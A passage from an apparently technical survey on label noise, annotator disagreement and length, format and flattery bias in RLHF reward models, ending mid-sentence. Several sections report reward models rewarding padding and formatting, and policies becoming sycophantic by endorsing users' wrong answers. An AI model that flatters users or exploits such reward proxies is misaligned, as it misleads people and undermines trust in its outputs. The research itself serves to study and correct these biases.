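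Reweighting is a gentler form of filtering, in which doubtful pairs stay in the data but count for less. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking would change after a small change to the model. In the paper's tests on HH-RLHF with added label errors, GAPO had higher held-out accuracy than other noise-robust methods, both with random flips and with flips that favoured shorter answers. But the paper warns against reading the weights as a measure of data quality, since a small change to the model can also reverse the ranking of a correctly labelled pair. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that under Dr. DPO, another reweighting method, a flipped pair keeps some influence on the policy even when the model is extremely confident that the label is wrong.

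All of these filters treat a label as a likely error when the model gives it a low probability, but this also happens when the pair is hard to judge or the annotator has a minority preference. If 90% of annotators prefer blunt feedback and 10% prefer gentle feedback, a filter may delete most of the second group's labels, and the cleaned data will then overstate how much people agree.

When errors are systematic, a filter can even remove the only labels that could counteract the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, annotators picked the longer answer 850 times, 250 of them wrongly. A filter built on a model that had learned to prefer longer answers would keep all 250 wrong labels and delete the 150 pairs where annotators correctly chose the shorter one.

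### Errors that depend on the example

The optimal-transport method from Pan and colleagues, called SelectiveRM, compares each label with those on similar texts. Optimal transport is a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. SelectiveRM matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions in four steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together.
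2. For each possible match, the method adds the distance between the two texts to the difference between the label on one and the predicted score of the other.
3. It finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the data and leaves the rest unmatched. If Cleanlab flagged 20% of the labels, the share is 80%.
4. The reward model updates on the matched responses only, and the process repeats.

A response whose label contradicts those on similar texts is hard to match, so the method tends to drop it. This assumes that similar texts should have similar labels. According to the paper, the method can fail when errors form a consistent pattern, such as a bias towards length.

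*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimates two error rates for each response, the chance that it is labeled bad if it is good and the chance that it is labeled good if it is bad. Flawed labels alone are generally not enough to determine these rates, so the method also needs a small set of clean labels, equal to 5% of the training data in the experiments. A small network estimates the two rates for every response, and the method uses them to estimate the true labels. It adjusts the network until these estimated labels, taken together with their texts, resemble the clean set as closely as possible. The reward model then trains with a version of the noise-corrected loss that uses each response's own rates.

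Both papers used the three datasets with the lowest flag rates, and neither experiment included HH-RLHF. They added errors to the training and validation labels but left the test labels unchanged, including any errors already in them. SelectiveRM's main experiment flipped 20% of the labels, while CleanRM's made the chance of a flip depend on the response. The papers report R² instead of held-out accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in the test labels that the model's scores explain, and a value below zero means that the model predicts worse than the average label would.

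| Experiment | Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flips | Ordinary | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| 20% flips | SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |
| Flips depend on response | Ordinary | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Flips depend on response | Corrected with one overall rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Flips depend on response | SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
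| Flips depend on response | CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

When errors depended on the response, a single overall error rate recovered only part of what separate rates recovered. The trained policies also improved, though unevenly. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, SelectiveRM raised a Qwen2.5 7B policy's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745, and CleanRM raised a Qwen3 8B policy's score from 0.665 to 0.794.

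When researchers add errors to labels themselves, they know the right answers, but they also choose the kind of error. Real errors may not follow the pattern that a method expects, and someone has to decide which labels belong in the clean set. One example in the CleanRM paper compares a reply offering practical help with one offering sympathy. It takes the practical reply as the true preference and counts annotators who prefer the sympathetic one as a source of noise. A different group of experts could have chosen the sympathetic reply as the true preference.

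### Students that outperform their labels

A model can sometimes correct label errors without any special method. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels produced by much smaller ones. The experiment stood in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. They kept the true labels for testing, so they could measure how accurate each large student model was and how often it agreed with its small supervisor.

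Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting but copied many of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. On a collection of 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the student closed nearly 80% of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and a large model trained on true labels, up from about 25% without the added term.

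The extra term also made students agree with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. For example, a supervisor might be right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Both students below correctly answer 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right, but they differ on the ones it gets wrong.

| Student | Supervisor's errors corrected | True accuracy | Agreement with supervisor |
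|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30% | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| With confidence term | 60% | 84.5% | 78.5% |

An evaluator who had only the supervisor's labels would see measured accuracy fall by nine points when true accuracy had risen by nine. On yes-or-no questions, a student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor exactly when it corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found students that did this in a handful of settings.

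Using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training reduced true accuracy for the same reason. With ordinary training on the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest closed ten percentage points more of the gap than stopping when accuracy on the supervisor's labels was highest.

Results were weakest in reward modelling, where students trained to predict human preferences from a smaller model's labels usually closed only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

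Later theory helps explain when students improve on their labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that a student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor. This result depends on the paper's assumptions about how the student learns, so disagreement alone does not prove that a student is right. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show that a student corrects its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. Scattered random errors are hard to fit because no simple rule predicts them, but a student can copy a preference for longer answers by counting words.

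## When annotators disagree: mistakes or different preferences

A label that looks like a mistake may instead record what a minority wants. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant why a program won't start, and each compares two replies. One reply gives only the command that fixes the problem, and the other explains every step. The 600 experienced programmers choose the command and the 400 beginners choose the explanation, and none of them is mistaken.

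A team that sees only the 60-40 split may decide that the command is the right answer and that 40% of the labels are wrong. If it then applies the correction for a known error rate, it will estimate that (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 100% of people prefer the command. Ordinary training would have put the two scores about 0.4 points apart, but training with the correction pushes them apart without limit.

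Suppose also that the wording of each question reveals whether a beginner wrote it. A reward model trained on the original labels can learn to score the replies differently for the two groups. If the team replaces the beginners' labels with the majority's choice, the model can't learn that difference.

| Training labels | Accuracy against the majority's choice | Accuracy against each person's own choice | Accuracy for beginners, against their own choice |
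|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's own choice | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority's choice only | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The "noise removal" raises measured accuracy by 40 points but lowers true accuracy by 40, and the whole loss falls on the beginners. The team has made a value judgment, that the majority decides where people differ, while believing it was removing errors. The rule may be defensible, but a test against majority labels can't reveal the loss, because those labels also leave out the beginners' preferences.

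If the questions don't reveal who is asking, no single score can satisfy both groups. The small gap that ordinary training leaves between the two answers' scores still shows that the annotators were divided, and the team could teach the policy to ask how much detail the user wants. After the correction, the scores look as if the annotators had all agreed.

### Where a split comes from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that kept several annotators' labels for each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have more than one cause, and the most common were:

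| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the responses, which can't show whether an annotator clicked the wrong button. A wrong click on a pair with one long and one short response could look like a disagreement about length. The "errors" row covers faults in the responses that some annotators missed or minded less, so no row counts wrong clicks.

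People who share the same values can still disagree when a prompt is ambiguous. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A clearer question would resolve that disagreement, but not one about whether a joke is offensive.

The Malaysian example comes from Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, who asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Three people judged three responses to each prompt. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, and the researchers argue that training towards a single preferred response would discard legitimate cultural viewpoints. But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate,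 a majority would still have accepted at least two responses for about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints, though the paper gives only a few examples. The researchers did not train a reward model, so their claim about the effect of training is untested.

Some annotators have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers suggest that the first annotator had no real opinion to report. The second may have formed a new opinion each time, seeing the answer first as balanced and later as evasive.

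Working conditions may also shift people's choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators under prolonged stress, perhaps from reading about abuse or self-harm, start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, an even split becomes 53-47. More labels would not remove the shift, because stress moves these annotators' choices in the same direction. The gap between the two responses' scores grows by only 0.12 points, but under the paper's formula, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would have about 3.3 times the odds of giving the comforting response.

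These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. The paper offers five predictions and a plan for testing them, but no measurements from preference annotators.

### Asking the same person again

When labels split 60-40, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whether the split comes from mistakes or different preferences. Having the same people label the pair again can distinguish the two causes. People will contradict themselves on 48% of repeats if everyone prefers the same response but errs 40% of the time, and never if 60% firmly prefer one response and 40% the other.

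Real annotators fall somewhere in between. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If every change came from independent slips, the error rate would be 20% per session. Differences between people can't explain these changes. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

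Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, an annotator's two scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content, the researchers attributed 25 to annotators having no real preference and 14 to annotators forming one on the spot. They had selected cases with large differences, so these counts don't show how common either problem is.

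Removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too lenient. But someone who rates nearly everything at 95 can't be very inconsistent, so the filter may select for strict annotators. Filtering would then make the ratings reflect a stricter view of harm while appearing to remove noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

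Repeat labelling also can't detect a mistake the annotator makes every time. An annotator who takes length as a sign of effort will probably do so again next week, and one who misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them the same way again. If stress affects an annotator's choices, a second session under the same conditions may produce the same choices.

### Asking for reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences between annotators. For each of 500 items, four annotators decided whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. They explained each label in a sentence, writing 1,933 explanations in all. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation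 for it.

In one item, the text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement said they could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the label.

The annotators stood by 89% of their explanations, but 38% of items had at least one label that counted as an error. After the researchers removed what annotators had rejected in their own work, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.69 when they kept only what at least two of the other three annotators accepted, partly because that rule removes labels that others dispute. Items still kept an average of 1.28 different labels, so review did not reduce every item to one right answer.

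The researchers also used the withdrawn labels to test automatic filters. About 15% of the distinct labels were errors. Among the 100 labels with the least support from the other annotators, 47 were errors. A filter that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability caught about 24 errors in its top 100, and GPT-4, which had access to the explanations, caught 46. Ranking labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them caught 35. Unpopular labels were therefore more likely than average to be wrong, but most were not errors by this definition.

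Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether annotators were aiming at one shared truth. They measured how much a label's acceptance depended on the item, the person judging it, and the pair of people. If the item matters most, some items are hard and it is reasonable to assume a single right answer. Pairs who keep accepting or rejecting each other's reasoning may have different standards. The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges and 0.23 for pairs.

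Chew and colleagues favour the view that the annotators had different standards. The numbers are less decisive, because the item mattered almost as much as the annotator. With only four annotators, one unusually strict one could also have a large effect. They also note that two people may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

Annotators may invent the reasons they give for their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. One person praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Reviewers can later catch explanations that make no sense, but a sensible explanation may still have had nothing to do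 with the original choice.

### What a reward model learns from pooled labels

Developers often train a reward model on many annotators' combined choices without including who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average win rate against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

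The result holds because, with little or no regularisation, training adjusts each response's score until the model's average predicted win rate for that response matches its actual average win rate. A response that wins more often on average must therefore end up with a higher score.

Suppose the assistant has three possible replies to the programming question. The experienced users, 60% of the total, prefer the command alone, then a short explanation, then a full tutorial. The beginners prefer the short explanation, then the tutorial, then the command alone.

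| Reply | Wins against command | Wins against short explanation | Wins against tutorial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full tutorial | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the short explanation first, although 60% of users prefer the command to it. The command would rank first if the dataset didn't include the tutorial. The short explanation may well be a good compromise, but the team never chose to weigh the two groups this way, and the result depends on which other replies the team happened to include.

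Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The comparisons therefore favour leaving that information out, even though it could determine whether the low-income minority can afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, though ordinary training ranks responses correctly if the hidden influences act like independent random noise of the same kind on every response. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme views dominate.

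Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. A low value suggests that hidden context had a large effect. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. Without information about which question the annotators had answered, one version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two together.

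A team can also use the range to avoid responses that would score very badly under one of the standards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% in one version, while accuracy on the helpfulness labels fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But a wide range shows only that something unrecorded affected the labels, which could be a difference in values, an ambiguous prompt or carelessness.

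Zhang and colleagues extended the approach by training on every annotator's label and on how strongly each annotator preferred a response. On MultiPref, their model had almost the same accuracy as an ordinary one, 66.4% against 66.3%, but it was better at detecting disagreement, which accuracy doesn't measure. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided annotators and one on which they agreed, it identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model.

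They also found that a language model judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs that divided people (74%) as on pairs that people agreed about (73%). Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge, they found six ambiguous ones where a model had asked for clarification. The clarifying response lost five times. A policy that asks the programmer how much detail to give could lose points in the same way.

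### When removing disagreement helps

Keeping every label has drawbacks too. If a reward model treats the rating of 10 for a polite greeting as a minority view, it learns a preference that perhaps nobody holds. On factual questions, the minority may also be the only people who noticed an error. If one annotator in four sees that a calculation is wrong, it would be a mistake to follow the majority or to record the split as a 75-25 difference in taste.

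Keeping minority labels in the training data can lower accuracy even when the test includes every annotator's choices. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on majority labels and on all labels, then tested both against every annotator's choices. Training on majority labels gave higher accuracy on MultiPref (66.3% against 64.8%) and slightly higher accuracy on HelpSteer2 (68.3% against 67.8%). A model that gives each response a single score can't score it differently for the two groups unless the prompt distinguishes them, so it gains little from the minority's labels.

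Leaving real errors in the data can do damage that accuracy barely reflects. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. As Wu reversed more, best-of-N selection with the resulting reward models brought less improvement, judged by a model trained on the original labels, even though the faulty models' own scores kept rising with N. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more harm than reversing them on the 30% with the largest. People may also reasonably disagree about close pairs, so deleting every minority label, or keeping every one, is risky on the pairs where errors do the most damage.

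When annotators disagree, Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to answers with no real preference behind them, rewrite questions that annotators misread, and keep genuine differences in preference for training. They accept that testing every label would cost too much, and suggest repeating a small subset of items instead. They say it is still an open question how large that subset must be to improve the data.

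## Removing length, format and flattery bias from reward models

When annotators favour one kind of answer, they often favour it only slightly. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, citing Singhal and colleagues, report that the longer response won 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on this data still learn a strong link between length and score, and policies trained on those scores write longer answers.

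### How a slight lean becomes a strong bias

Suppose two responses differ only in length and the longer one wins 60% of the time. As with the earlier 60-40 split, ordinary training then scores it about 0.4 points higher. The preference for length grows when developers use the scores. Best-of-N selection always picks the highest-scoring response, so a 60% preference becomes 100%. In reinforcement learning, a fully trained policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(score gap / β). With β = 0.1, the 0.4-point gap multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 58.

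A reward model can also detect length much more easily than it can check a proof, so it can easily learn to use length as a shortcut. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways DPO can learn a spurious feature, one that predicts the labels without affecting quality. They assume that the implicit reward is a weighted sum of features. The simpler way occurs when chosen responses have more of the feature on average than rejected ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that the model starts learning such a difference from the first training step.

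A reward model can also learn a bias toward a feature that tends to accompany real quality. Suppose chosen responses have no more headings than rejected ones on average, but have more in the pairs where they are clearly better. The reward model can then attribute some of the better content's value to the headings. Both effects come from the kind of data the team collects, so more comparisons from the same source will not remove them.

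The bias towards flattery is less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded how much responses validated the user in three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data favors agreement in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and whether the user's claim is true.

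A policy can still become more sycophantic after training on such data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this to how the reward model scores the responses that the starting policy already tends to write. If responses that endorse the user's view score higher on average than responses that correct it, training makes endorsement more common. Much therefore depends on whether the reward model can identify good corrections.

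### How biased current reward models are

*One Bias After Another* measured several biases in five reward models. Four are recent and among the strongest available. The fifth, built on the older language model DeBERTa, had no special training against length bias.

The length test used school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then padded the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

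The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell. The agreement test took questions the reward model had got right, added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging | Accepts user's wrong answer |
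|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they were similar in length, but it chose the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was padded. The four newer models lost accuracy on padded answers. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness, and the researchers conclude that this can create a bias against long answers.

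On RewardBench 2, however, the same four models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The longer responses may have been better, or the models may penalize padding rather than length. A team that ran only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about which way to correct.

The models' scores also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other four models favoured the first. To test for bias towards the style of particular language models, the researchers calculated how likely each response was under one language model compared with nine others. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively likely under Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Most other correlations were weaker, and their average size was about 0.1. The researchers treat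 this pattern as a bias towards familiar phrasing, although a correlation can't rule out that the text was also better.

Reward models show format bias on RM-Bench, which presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the Easy split the correct answer has the richer style, in the Hard split the incorrect one does, and in the Normal split the styles match. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 88% on Easy, 74% on Normal and 46% on Hard. They therefore did slightly worse than guessing when the incorrect answer had the richer style.

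### Separating length from quality

ODIN, an early correction introduced by Chen, Zhu and colleagues in 2024, splits the reward model's score in two. A shared network feeds two small output layers, or heads, and training fits the sum of their scores to the annotators' choices. Training also pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other head's score to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other head's score. The penalty uses a linear correlation, so it can miss a curved relationship between length and score.

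Post-hoc calibration adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve to a batch of scored responses to estimate the typical score at each length. They use a local regression, which gives the most weight to responses of similar length. They then subtract the typical score for each response's length from its actual score.

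Suppose responses of 400 words typically score 2.0 and responses of 100 words typically score 1.2. A 400-word response scoring 2.3 leads a 100-word response scoring 1.8 by 0.5 points. The expected lead from length is 0.8 points, so after calibration the short response is ahead by 0.3.

Huang and colleagues treat the whole curve as bias because they assume that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero, whatever their lengths.

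They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average when they combined calibration with a simple length penalty, and the largest loss was about one point. Models with little length bias changed few of their choices. Subtracting a similar curve for Markdown features raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

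To test the effect on policies, they used the scores to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained on those pairs with DPO. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and a statistical adjustment offsets its bias toward long ones. Compared with the original scores, calibrated scores raised this length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B.

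FiMi-RM learns the curve and retrains the reward model against it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, proceed in three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the usual length bias.
2. A small second network sees only the length of each response and learns to produce numbers that correlate with the reward model's scores.
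3. The reward model continues training on the annotators' choices, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the second network's predictions. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then flattened and sometimes dipped. A straight-line penalty strong enough for short responses would therefore lower the scores of long ones too much.

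Zhao and colleagues trained on part of HH-RLHF and split the test pairs by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter response. They also re-ran ODIN on the same data:

| Reward model from Qwen2.5 7B | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% |
| ODIN | 70.08% | 78.61% | 59.50% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.75% | 73.60% | 65.70% |

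FiMi-RM's accuracy rose by almost nine points on comparisons that the shorter response had won and fell by seven on those that the longer response had won. Its overall accuracy fell slightly because the longer response had won 58% of the comparisons.

### Removing a direction from the model's activations

A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. If a direction in the space of activations corresponds to length, a team can remove it without retraining the model. *One Bias After Another* finds the direction by subtracting the average activations for concise answers from the average for padded answers to the same questions. It then deletes the part of each response's activations along that direction.

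The effect on the score is easy to calculate if the last layer takes a weighted sum of the activations. Write h for the activations, w for the weights and p for the direction, scaled to length one. Then

new score = w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

The term p·h measures how much of the feature the response has, and w·p measures how much the model rewards that feature. If the model doesn't use the direction p, w·p is zero and the correction changes nothing. If the model penalises length, w·p is negative and the correction raises the scores of long answers, so the same procedure can fix a bias for or against a feature.

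After this correction, accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork Qwen 8B. For DeBERTa, it fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. The researchers count this as a success too, because DeBERTa had been choosing those answers for their length. It was already no better than chance on short answers, but its preference for long ones had hidden this weakness until the correction.

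Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this statistically non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points and DeBERTa 2.2, while the two 8B Skywork models hardly changed.

The paper also used the length correction in best-of-64 selection, with directions fitted on separate prompts. On maths problems, the share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, where the share rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. On AlpacaEval prompts, selecting with the corrected scores beat selecting with the original scores for four of the five models, after adjusting for length.

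Removing a hedging direction eliminated the average penalty for uncertain but correct answers, but it also weakened a preference the researchers wanted to keep. On GSM8K questions that Skywork Llama 8B answered correctly, the model scored the direct answer above the hedged one every time before the removal and only 60% of the time afterwards.

Stated confidence gave more uneven results. The researchers added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to answers and measured how well the level each reward model preferred correlated with whether the answer was right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, while removing half left the Llama model at 0.35. The Llama model's preference for confident answers had apparently carried some information about correctness.

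The method largely failed when applied to agreement with the user. The researchers removed a direction that separates answers that agree with the user's suggestion from those that disagree, then tested all five models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, the models became significantly less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. But in 17 of the 20, they became significantly less likely to benefit from a correct suggestion on questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

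| Reward model and benchmark | Accepts wrong suggestion, before | After | Benefits from correct suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B, GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B, MMLU | 34.6% | 35.9% | 35.5% | 37.5% |

On GSM8K, AllenAI's model got worse in both respects. The direction represents agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right, so deleting it removes both useful and harmful agreement. Simple classifiers using the models' activations were also poor at distinguishing the two. The researchers therefore classify sycophancy as a complex bias, along with sensitivity to model-specific style.

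SteerRM targets individual features inside the reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove the formatting without changing the words. They looked for features that were consistently stronger in the formatted versions, chose ten from the reward model's early layers, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. One of the features they found responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

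Bias correction raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by 7.3 points across six reward models, but lowered it by 5.1 points on the Easy split and by 1.0 point on the Normal split, where formatting can't help or hurt. In another test on one of the models, adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and applying the same correction to politeness raised it to 66.0%.

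Sun and colleagues also tried directly subtracting the average difference between activations for formatted and plain text. This raised one Skywork model's Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, far more than SteerRM did. But its Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and its Normal accuracy from 74.9% to 54.0%, because the model now favoured plain text almost regardless of content. High Hard accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a good correction unless Normal accuracy is also maintained.

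### Changing the training pairs

Natural responses rarely differ only in length, so Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, created pairs that do. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was longer and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, and others kept the length but changed the content. A classifier checked whether the meaning had changed.

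Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues shorten A to B's length without changing what it says. If the model now prefers B, they attribute its original preference to length. They then train a new model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer the original A to a version of the same length with worse content. They count a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites reverse the model's choice, and 47% of pairs met this test. The new labels depend on the old model's judgement of answers of equal length, so its other biases can pass to the new model.

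On Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred a much shorter response, the correction raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. That is close to chance, so the model was no longer systematically wrong but still could not identify the better answer. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was also near chance, at 48.6% before the correction and 50.6% after. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, but gains in other categories offset the fall. Yet a policy trained on the corrected scores had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained on the original scores.

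Tie training uses pairs that are equally good and differ only in a suspect feature, such as the same answer with and without bullet points. Each version counts as the winner half the time. If m is the score gap between the two versions, the average penalty is

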